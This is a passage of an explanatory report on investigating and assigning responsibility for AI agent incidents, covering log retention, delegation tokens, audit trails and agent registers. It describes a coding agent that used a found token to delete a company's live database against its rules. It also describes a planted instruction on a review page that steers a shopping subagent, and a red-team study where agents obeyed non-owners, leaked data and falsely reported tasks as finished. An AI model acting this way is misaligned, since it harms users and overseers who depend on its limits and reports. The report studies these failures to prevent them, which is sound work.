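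The word "cognitive" labels a visible fault in what the agent did. It doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. The model's written reasoning can help test all three kinds of cause, but research has found that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so an investigator has to check it against the agent's actions.

The groups overlap but are useful because they suggest different repairs. Nora's cognitive error was confusing two men with the same surname. A contextual factor might be a licensing notice that gave no first name, and a system factor might be software that never compared licence numbers. The licensing authority could fix the notice, and the agent builder could add the comparison.

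Without an agent's records, outsiders can only guess why it failed. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email containing a hidden command could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what had happened. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan couldn't tell from the notices whether Copilot had mistaken the command for the user's request or had distinguished the two and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. Judging whether the fix was adequate would also require the change log.

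### What to keep, and for how long

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers store by default all inputs and outputs of the model and the agent's other parts, with times, version numbers and anonymised user and session labels. They should also record how the agent got access to each tool and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An incident report could contain an edited version of these records, with the full version available to investigators on request. For a severe incident, investigators might also need to rerun the same model version, perhaps on the developer's premises.

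The paper recommends an initial retention period that a company can extend when an incident needs more investigation, and longer storage for riskier work such as financial decisions. Its example is Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

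Thirty days can be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the tip had come from a customer's agent with a 30-day log, the record would have disappeared 42 days before the discovery. But keeping logs longer increases the risk to privacy, because they can contain people's medical questions, bank details and private messages. A company could reduce that risk by deleting most of the conversation early and keeping a list of what the agent did to outside systems, which is the part a stranger is most likely to complain about.

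### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

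The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test area separate from the live service, when it came across login details that didn't match. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to send Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single command to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

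The backups seemed to be gone too, and the most recent other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He disputes Crane's complaint that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular jobs. He says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process made the most powerful kind the easiest to create. Both agree that the token in this case could do far more than PocketOS needed, and that Railway's API, through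 which other programs send it commands, deleted the volume at once. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

Crane and Abdelwahab each had a reason to be selective. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and he lists failures by Cursor and Railway but hardly any by PocketOS. Abdelwahab was defending a product. Neither published the agent's full log.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test area, hadn't checked, and had broken its rules against destructive commands. Crane calls this reply a "confession" and presents it as the agent "on the record", but it is better treated as a lead to investigate. The log could show whether the agent had checked anything, but the agent gave its explanation afterwards, in answer to an accusing question.

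A human had made nearly the same mistake on Railway eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a customer with two volumes attached to one database tried to fix the conflict through the same API and deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, because the 48-hour safeguard applied only to the website. Railway's system later marked the thread as solved. If the company had treated that request as an incident rather than a customer's slip, it might well have closed the gap before the agent found it.

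| Party | Contributing decision | What the agent's name would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Used a token from an unrelated file and deleted a volume without checking or asking | Which log to read, if the name picks out the running copy |
| Anthropic, model developer | Released a model that could do this despite written rules | Which model version to test |
| Cursor, agent builder | Relied on safeguards that failed to stop the command | Which product was involved, but not why the safeguards failed |
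| PocketOS, deployer | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway | Nothing |
| Railway, cloud provider | Made the broadest token the easiest to create, and let its API delete data immediately | Nothing |

Crane already knew which product and model he was using, and Railway could tell from the token whose account it was. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists Crane as a deployer and Anthropic as a developer. This fairly identifies who was involved but doesn't explain why the data disappeared. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the agent a larger role, attributing the harm to its "autonomous decision". The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the organisation's views.

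An identifier might also have helped by marking the request as an agent's. The request looked to Railway like any script's, but if it had been labeled, Railway could have held it until a person approved it. A delay on every deletion would give the same protection without a label, and it would also have saved antjanlaban's data.

By 1 May, Railway (2026) had made deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours and had also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promised another look at how customers create tokens, but did not give a date or name a person to do it, which a strict postmortem would have included.

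Crane wanted providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also argued that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", so the systems that receive the agent's commands have to enforce the limits. The events support him, since the agent had been given written rules against destructive commands and the deletion went ahead anyway. PocketOS also needed to make changes, mainly keeping tokens away from agents and storing a recent backup with a different provider, and it could have done both without waiting for anyone else.

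### Candour and evidence

AI companies already write postmortems. When users complained in April that Claude Code had been getting worse for weeks, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the technical causes in its postmortem. Companies have less reason to be so open when a stranger has been hurt and might sue.

Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. This information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. If one of the car rental firms sued Railway over the disruption that Saturday, the employee's reply to antjanlaban could help prove that Railway knew its API bypassed the safeguard. A company that expects such a lawsuit may tell its staff to write less down, which would deprive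 both the victim and the engineers of the record.

American aviation law deals with this partly by separating facts from conclusions. Plaintiffs suing for damages can't use the NTSB's final report, which includes its finding of probable cause. They can use the investigators' factual reports and look for other evidence, but they have to persuade the jury of the cause themselves.

Pilots and other aviation workers can also report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection excludes crimes and accidents, so it mostly covers close calls, where there is a lot to learn and usually nobody to compensate.

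A similar rule for AI agents could guarantee victims the logs while protecting a company's own analysis of them. That would be reasonable for PocketOS, because the command and the token were easy to understand, but less so for a victim who received thousands of pages of model output and no explanation. Aviation avoids this problem because the NTSB employs independent experts and can demand evidence. Investigators of AI incidents often need an invitation from the company, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

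American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. Railway could therefore add its 48-hour delay without giving its customers that proof. But the rule covers the repair itself, and may not cover a blog post explaining what was wrong before it.

### What companies have to report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked providers to give authorities the chain of events and a root cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them. The EU hadn't yet explained how to do this analysis.

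California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. California exempts these reports from its public records law. The exemption should encourage candour, but it also means a victim can't get a report through a public records request.

All three laws focus on the developers of powerful models. In the PocketOS incident, that would have been Anthropic, although Cursor, Railway and PocketOS made many of the important decisions and held much of the evidence. The state laws also mainly address catastrophic risks, so they probably wouldn't cover a few days of lost car bookings.

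The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would add a national duty to report. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), developers of certain kinds of AI would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, with fines of up to $2 million for violations. The bill would also cover a model's attempts to get around controls or resist being switched off. But because the deadline runs from discovery, it wouldn't make companies search harder for incidents. In the Philadelphia case, the seven days would not have started until Anthropic found the tip.

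The White House acted faster but less precisely. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the Super Intelligence Force's statement of 9 October in full. The Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional". Unlike the aviation rules, the statement didn't define an incident, and it didn't protect a company or employee who reported one. But the Force did insist on openness towards the people affected, which confidential reports to a regulator don't guarantee.

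Three federal agencies followed in mid-October with more detailed, voluntary advice on training and testing advanced agents. As Hoefer describes the advice, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside is affected. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses. They recommend tamper-resistant logs, root cause analysis, a written report, and stronger controls before the system runs again.

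This definition treats the AI system as the source of the incident, so a careless reader could conclude that it settles who caused the harm. The advice on root causes guards against this. A report on the PocketOS incident would begin with "the agent exceeded its limits," but the investigator would still have to explain the token, the missing delay and the backups.

In November the administration apparently shifted towards protecting companies that report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, says the Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary disclosure. This resembles the FAA's leniency towards pilots, but it wouldn't by itself stop a victim from suing, because it limits only regulators' penalties. Even so, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script*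 at the end of that month that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

Trout and colleagues would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database for others, modelled on NASA's. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practice, which helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths. If insurers required these reports, a victim's claim could produce the analysis that fear of lawsuits might otherwise suppress. The requirement could also cover accidents like the one at PocketOS, which are too small for the laws on catastrophic risk, as long as someone involved has insurance that covers agents.

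## Tracing an action back to a person

The token the agent used to delete PocketOS's database identified the company's account, but not the agent's task or who had assigned it. Engineers want to replace tokens like this with a delegation chain, a record of each grant of authority from a person, through any number of agents, to the final action.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature and the message match. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that was or whether the message is true.

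A token, such as one issued through OAuth, usually has a scope, meaning the actions it allows, and an expiry time. A calendar app might use a token to read your flight bookings until midnight without having your airline password.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A safer kind works only with a private key, so a thief who copies just the token can't use it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, describes a version in which the agent creates a new signature for every request, covering the time and the address it is writing to.

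The issuer can also revoke a token before it expires, but this works only if the service checks for revoked tokens. A shop that updates its list of revoked tokens once an hour may accept a revoked one for most of that hour, so issuers also keep expiry times short. Another method keeps the real credential in a vault and gives the agent only a reference to it. The vault then makes the call for the agent or issues a single-use token, and the owner can revoke access by cancelling the reference.

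### Passing authority to an agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding agents to OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. Their scheme uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the company that runs the login, known as the identity provider, and represents the person who logged in.
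- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token refers to the other two. The user signs it, and it sets out what the agent may do, until when, and where a service can check for revocation.

A service that receives all this can confirm that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user allowed this kind of request. But it can trace the agent to a person only if the user's login is tied to that person's real identity. South and colleagues would accept an email account as the user's identity, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have opened an email account under any name.

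In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask for a stronger link, which they call identity binding: checking somebody's legal identity and attaching it to the agent or its acts, much as a number plate and a registry connect a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private, as the bank does in Arbel and colleagues' credit-card model. They think binding is useful even if the person it identifies shares responsibility with others, such as a manager who reviewed the agent's work or the company that employs them both.

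South and colleagues think, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, that instructions in a prompt aren't a reliable enough limit by themselves. They suggest that the user describe the limits in ordinary language, a language model translate them into exact rules, and the user check those rules before conventional software enforces them. For example, if someone writes that an agent may use one project's files but nothing financial, the rules would list the permitted folders and block one called "financials2023".

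Software can restrict an agent to certain resources more easily than to certain tasks. It can block a folder, for example, but it can't easily tell whether an email is part of "drafting the report". The agent could ask the user about doubtful cases, but people who get too many requests soon approve them without reading them.

An agent that passes work to a subagent should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably less. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an IETF draft by an individual contributor, points out that ordinary bearer tokens give an outsider no way to verify that this rule was followed. Often only the company that issued the token enforces the rule, and everyone else has to trust that company.

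### Logs that show tampering

Tokens record what an agent was allowed to do, and logs record what it did. But whoever keeps a log can usually edit it, which is a problem if the victim wants to sue the company that keeps it.

Hashes let outsiders detect whether the company has changed its records. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. The company combines the hashes of all the records in a batch into a single hash, includes that hash in the next batch, and gives copies of it to outsiders. If the company later alters or deletes a record, its hashes no longer match the outsiders' copies.

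*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party record its own part of a task, with a shared trace number linking the records. An independent log can then issue a receipt proving that a record existed at a certain time. Separate evidence, called attestation, can show what software was running and how it was configured when the agent acted.

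Neither method catches every false record. If a company writes a false record and seals it immediately, the seal preserves the falsehood. The defence is to compare records from parties with no reason to protect one another. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design doesn't cover collusion among everyone involved, or a service that refuses to record what happened.

### A purchase of up to $100

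Marta asks her assistant, an AI agent, to buy a desk lamp for no more than $100 in total. She signs a delegation token that sets this limit and expires at six o'clock. The assistant gives a shopping subagent a narrower token that covers two named shops for the next half hour. The subagent finds a lamp for $84 and sends a signed order.

Before charging Marta's card, the shop checks that the signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked either token, that the subagent's authority falls within the assistant's, and that $84 is under the limit. The shop needs a delivery address, but it doesn't need her legal name to confirm the limit. As Flanagan notes, a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who gave it.

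Kühlewind and Birkholz's four kinds of record would cover the purchase as follows.

| Kind of record | What it captures | Marta's lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user asked for and approved | "Buy me a desk lamp, $100 at most" |
| Authorization transition | Each change in what an agent may do | The assistant's spending limit rises from nothing to $100 |
| Delegation | Authority that passes from one agent to another | The subagent may buy from two shops for half an hour |
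| Action | What happened at the service, as the service saw it | An order for $84 from the subagent, on Marta's behalf |

### A charge of $340

Suppose the subagent orders a $340 lamp and the shop charges Marta for it. The shop had a signed limit of $100, so the record proves that she didn't authorise the charge and that the shop accepted the order anyway. She has a strong case for a refund.

The record doesn't show why the order was placed. The subagent may have misread a price, or the assistant may have described the task badly, and an investigator would need both agents' inputs and outputs to find out. It is also unclear how careless the shop was. Otsuka and colleagues note that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so the shop's software may have received the limit in a form it couldn't interpret.

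Who is accountable depends heavily on where Marta put the limit. If she had put it only in her prompt and not in the token, the shop would have proof that the $340 was validly authorized, and her complaint would be against whoever supplied the assistant. A limit on each purchase instead of the total would also have failed, because the subagent could have bought four lamps at $85 each. If it had bought each lamp from a different shop, no shop could have noticed the total, so whoever stores her card details would have to track it.

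### A bad lamp for $95

In another version, someone has hidden instructions on a page of lamp reviews for shopping agents to ignore every other offer and buy one lamp. The subagent buys it for $95. The lamp is worth about $15 and stops working within a week.

This time every check succeeds because the signatures are genuine, the tokens are current, and the price is within the limit. The record proves that the subagent had authority to spend Marta's money, so she may well have to pay the shop. It doesn't prove that the bad purchase was her fault. Whoever planted the text is to blame, and the agent builder may have been careless in letting the agent treat text on a web page as an instruction. The shop may have arranged for the text to be planted, or it may know nothing about it.

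Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its valid permissions. Otsuka and colleagues argue that every current method authenticates the container, such as a token or a certificate, rather than the model, the prompt or the intended action. An agent can therefore pass every check and go wrong a moment later. If the subagent kept a copy of the page, an investigator could find the planted text, but may be unable to trace it to a person because nobody signed it. The limit kept Marta's loss to $95.

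The chain is more useful when an instruction changes as it passes between agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Linked records could show where the request for a low price was lost, and so which of the three businesses the user should ask for a refund.

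### A stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the subagent's private key and token, and orders a $99 lamp for delivery to another address. The signature is valid, so the shop has no reason to refuse. The record proves that someone used the key, but not that the subagent did. It would look the same if Marta had ordered the lamp for a friend and then denied it.

Better cryptography can make misattribution worse for the innocent owner of a key, because people are more likely to believe a signed record than an ordinary log. During the Hugging Face break-in, the agents carried out some of their activity under the credentials of real users who had nothing to do with it. A signed record of that activity would have been even stronger evidence against those users.

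Attestation could help, since an order from the thief's computer would lack evidence that the approved software was running on the approved machine. Expiry and revocation limit the damage. They also help to divide the loss, because the shop may be more responsible for an order it accepted after Marta revoked the token than for one it accepted before. But it takes an ordinary investigation to establish whether Marta, the agent builder or the company that hosts the agent let the thief copy the key.

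### A borrowed credential

The assistant could also let the subagent use the assistant's token instead of creating a narrower one. The subagent could then buy a lamp for $90 from a third shop that Marta's token allowed but the assistant had meant to exclude. The shop's record would show an order from the assistant and prove that Marta's authority covered the price, but it would contain no sign of the subagent.

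An investigator wouldn't find the choice of lamp in the assistant's log. This may not matter much to Marta if one company supplies both agents, since she would complain to that company either way. But if the subagent could belong to another company, the assistant's supplier could take the blame for that company's software, or could invent a subagent to blame, and the shop's record wouldn't show which had happened.

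The usual remedy is a token that names the user and the acting agent in separate fields. Many organisations are far from using it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

### Who may give the orders

Marta's assistant takes instructions through an account she has logged in to. An agent that reads email or takes part in a group chat receives messages from many people and has to determine which of them may give it instructions.

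In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. But the agents also carried out some instructions from people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and were vulnerable to people who posed as the owner.

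The paper warns against treating a displayed name as proof of authority. Discord users choose their own display names, so if an agent's software trusts those names, anyone who copies the owner's name can give the agent orders. Software could prevent this by requiring the owner's signature before carrying out a dangerous command. That would help less with ordinary email, where an agent has to read messages from strangers and act on some of them.

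Responsibility is hard to assign when an agent obeys someone other than its owner. The non-owner gave the order, the owner gave the agent the power to carry it out, and the provider trained a model that complied. The agents could also edit their own instruction files, so the owner might not have approved the instructions they were following at the time. A delegation chain would show that the owner had not authorized the order. That would help clear the owner of ordering the act, but the owner may still have been careless in giving an agent so much access.

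Agents' own reports were poor evidence, too. Several times an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it hadn't. This is a good reason to have the shop record the purchase instead of relying on the subagent's account.

The researchers were looking for failures and counted even a single example, so the study doesn't show how common these problems are. Some attacks failed, such as when one agent refused to help forge the sender of an email.

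### Assigning causes from the record

Even with the records in Marta's case, somebody still has to work out which acts caused the harm. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) try to automate that step for groups of agents and robots. Their system, also called Audita, is unrelated to the AUDIT proposal at the IETF.

Every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and declares the effect it intends. After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding certain other messages fixed. Each message in such a set gets this grade:

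grade = 1 / (messages in the set + messages held fixed)

If one command caused the accident by itself, its grade is 1. If two robots each gave a command that would have been enough alone, removing only one wouldn't prevent the accident but removing both would, so each command gets ½. If two factories each dump 20 kg of pollutant at the same moment and the fish die, neither factory is responsible under Jiang and Naumov's test, but Audita's formula would give each ½. The grades needn't add up to 1, so a court that has to divide 100% of the fault couldn't simply copy them.

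Audita then reruns the events without the suspected cause to confirm that the harm disappears. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a duty that somebody had registered for it. This protects agents from being framed. For example, a dishonest agent could follow a rule to do harm only when another agent sends its usual message. That innocent message would then be a real cause of the harm, but Audita would report its sender as involved and not culpable.

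Du and Chen tested this on a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems, with some faults deliberately introduced. They worked out the correct grades for each failure from its causes and the agents' duties. In 138 of 145 failures, responsibility fell on both a solver that had made the error and an aggregator that had a duty to combine the answers properly, so a label naming only the solver would miss the aggregator. The average error against the correct grades was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for an older method from game theory, and 0.159 for Audita, which didn't have the answers to the problems. The older method beat Audita when the team ran on the weakest of the three models tested.

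They also built simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on any of the main types, but the correct answers came from the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so this result mostly confirms that the program applies the theory correctly. The comparison with language models is more informative. On 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models identified a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, a robot struck a worker because nobody had sent the command to stop it. Audita identified the party that should have sent the command, while the language models usually assigned blame to an innocent party unless the prompt listed the party at fault as a candidate.

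Culpability depends as much on an agent's registered duties as on what caused the harm. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the case of the $95 lamp, a subagent whose only duties were to buy a lamp and stay under $100 would be involved but not culpable. If it also had a duty to ignore instructions on web pages, the same purchase could count as a breach. A company that writes the duties for its own agents could therefore largely decide the verdict in advance.

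Audita also depends on demanding conditions. It assumes that no one steals a key, so it would treat the thief's order as the subagent's own conduct. It covers only influences that pass through the recorded channel, so it would miss whoever planted the text in the reviews. Exact reruns require the same model with the same settings. With a commercial model on someone else's servers, the result is only a statistical estimate.

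Even under ideal conditions, an agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that where this is possible, no standard based only on recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. They offer Audita's verdicts as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, which would still have to decide who pays.

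### How far the standards have got

No finished standard covers all of Marta's chain. The most mature part is proving which program is making a request. The IETF's WIMSE group works on identities for running programs, and Block, a payments company, already uses this approach together with OAuth. OAuth also handles a single step of delegation well. In their April 2026 survey, however, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along a chain of several agents verify the chain back to a person. One draft that combined the existing pieces for agents still had only the placeholder "TODO Security" for its security section.

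The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, doesn't require separate authentication for each tool, so an agent that connects to a server can generally use every tool on it. A tool call also carries no verifiable link to the permission that authorized it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's design is the basis for a proposed IETF working group called AUDIT. The IETF declined the first request for a session (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*) in July. It held the session at its November meeting in San Francisco as a "birds of a feather" gathering, where it discusses whether a problem deserves a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and gave the most time, half an hour, to the group's scope and charter. So AUDIT was still agreeing on the problem, and the field names in Kühlewind and Birkholz's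 sample records are only placeholders.

Old systems will make the chain harder to complete. When the organisers announced their plans in May, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an ordinary API key. Neither normally records who delegated what, so one such step may be enough to break the link between the shop's record and Marta's.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has worked on tokens that name both the user and the agent. It has also standardised a way for an agent to request approval through the user's phone when the user isn't logged in. Otsuka and colleagues object that agents make more requests than people can keep up with. That is a fair objection if the agent asks about every step, but one message about a $340 lamp would hardly burden Marta.

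NIST, the American standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity for software and AI agents. The paper lists five areas of work, including authentication, authorization and protection against planted instructions, but as of April NIST had no guidance on how to put them into practice. Another part of NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February.

### People who don't take part

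Identity providers, delegation tokens and outside logs are optional. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained weights, can run an agent without any of them. Four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* used such a model, Kimi K2.5. The company that hosts a model can search its own records and close a customer's account, but a developer can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer.

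Other people can still refuse to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to browsers warning users about websites without a secure connection. A shop could reject orders from agents without a delegation token, and a bank already has to verify who its customers are. Such refusals give ordinary users a reason to get credentials for their agents, but only once enough shops recognise the same ones. Somebody whose agent only needs to post on a message board has much less reason to get them.

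The agent can also pretend to be a person, so a website that wants to exclude unidentified agents may have to ask visitors to prove they are human. South and colleagues discuss credentials that could show this without revealing a name. They would reduce the number of fake accounts one person could run, but wouldn't stop that person from lending their credential to an agent.

Chan and colleagues point out that tools for reversing an agent's actions are useful to whoever adopts them, even if few others do. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one example. A service that needs to hear from strangers is harder to protect. The Philadelphia police could have blocked the false tip by requiring everyone who reports a murder to identify themselves, but would probably have lost some genuine witnesses too.

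## Registers of AI agents

A delegation chain is of little use to a victim if it ends at an email account that anyone could have opened. A register could help by linking an agent, or the company behind it, to a named person under a court's jurisdiction. The schemes that governments have proposed or begun to build differ in what they record, who can search them, whether registration is compulsory, and how they treat unregistered agents.

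| Scheme | What goes on the register | Who can look it up | Compulsory? | What happens to the unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | Providers of agents, including people who run their own | Unclear, though planned standards would let platforms check | Yes, for agents that use a large platform's special interface | Platforms may refuse them |
| China's identity layer | Single agents, each tied to a person or organisation | Legal authorities, through two agencies | No | Services that require proof can refuse them |
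| Singapore's framework | Each agent, in its organisation's own records | The organisation | No | Nothing |
| EU database | High-risk AI systems and their providers | Mostly open to the public | Yes, once the duties apply | The provider risks a fine |

How much a register helped the plumber would depend on these choices. If it listed providers, he might find the company that sells the agent software without learning that the home-repairs directory had deployed Nora. If it listed individual agents but only officials could read it, he would have to persuade an official to check it.

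### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote his bill mainly to let people choose their agents. A user could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings on any platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

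Senator Warner published a discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), in June. Under the draft, anyone who offers or operates an agent it covers is a provider, even if they run it only for themselves. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. It is unclear from the draft whether the agent could start work in the meantime.

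Certification would be a further step, with independent bodies publishing standards and assessing agents periodically. The FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with its duties unless someone showed otherwise. A certification body could not get most of its revenue from any one provider or platform, but it could get all of it from the providers it certifies. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis because the banks whose securities they rated paid their fees.

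A registered agent would have to follow its user's directions, act with the care of a prudent person and record its actions in real time. It couldn't pass the user's authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agent broke these duties. Fines could be heavy, because each affected user would count as a separate violation.

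Nearly all of this protects the user. Warner said that agents must be accountable "to the people they serve", according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). The user can request the agent's records and have them deleted. Users, platforms and "a custodial user agent", the draft's term for the software itself, may complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't mention people whom the software has harmed. If Nora had posted on a platform large enough for the bill to cover, the plumber would have had no right to see her records and no formal way to complain about her provider.

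The bill doesn't settle who pays, either. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that analysed the version Warner introduced, found no rule for dividing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when a properly authenticated agent exceeds its authority. For example, a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" could get a far more expensive booking than expected, and the register would only confirm whose agent made it. Victims would keep any claims they now have under state law, unless that law conflicted with the Act.

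Providers could also avoid the register. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate "door" and doesn't deal with an agent that operates the user's own browser. Staufer and colleagues found that some agents already pass for an ordinary browser.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the liability bills, will lapse if it doesn't pass in the current Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that the technical prerequisites for secure access by agents weren't yet in place. The bill would give NIST 180 days to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration.

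### China's split-knowledge design

China has several projects under way. In June 2026 its standards agency released seven documents on how agents should identify, find and work with one another, as SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes. The documents are voluntary, but the agency plans to make agents' identity codes mandatory after pilot projects. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported in July that organisers had issued the first 2,000 or so codes to agents in important industries. In October a government research institute opened a separate identity network to applicants, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

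*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese project that tries to make agents traceable without telling the businesses they deal with who owns them. In its method, called split-knowledge binding, one government body knows the owner and another knows the agent.

To register, a person first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The service then gives the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, a reference number instead of a name. Each organisation receives a different number for the same person, so two organisations can't match their records by comparing numbers. The State Information Center links the number to the agent's public key and gives the agent a credential, which confirms that a verified person registered the agent without identifying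 that person. A third body, which manages China's internet addresses, issues the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

Suppose an agent registered in this way takes a deposit from a student for a flat that doesn't exist. The rental website required proof of registration and kept a record of it. The student can't look up the owner, and neither can the website. The disclosure would go as follows:

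1. The student reports the fraud, and a legal authority, such as the police or a court, takes up the case.
2. The authority gets the website's record, which identifies the agent.
3. The authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for that agent. The Center does so without learning the owner's name.
4. The authority orders the Ministry of Public Security's service to match the number to a name. The service does so without learning which agent was involved.
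5. The authority, which alone has both halves, can now connect the agent to its owner.

A thief who stole either database would get only half of the link, and a platform would have no names to sell or lose. This improves on requiring everyone to show identity documents to every website. But both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops officials who can give orders to both from linking the records. Police would usually investigate a fraud case, and they come under the ministry that holds the names, so they might need only the reference number from an outside body.

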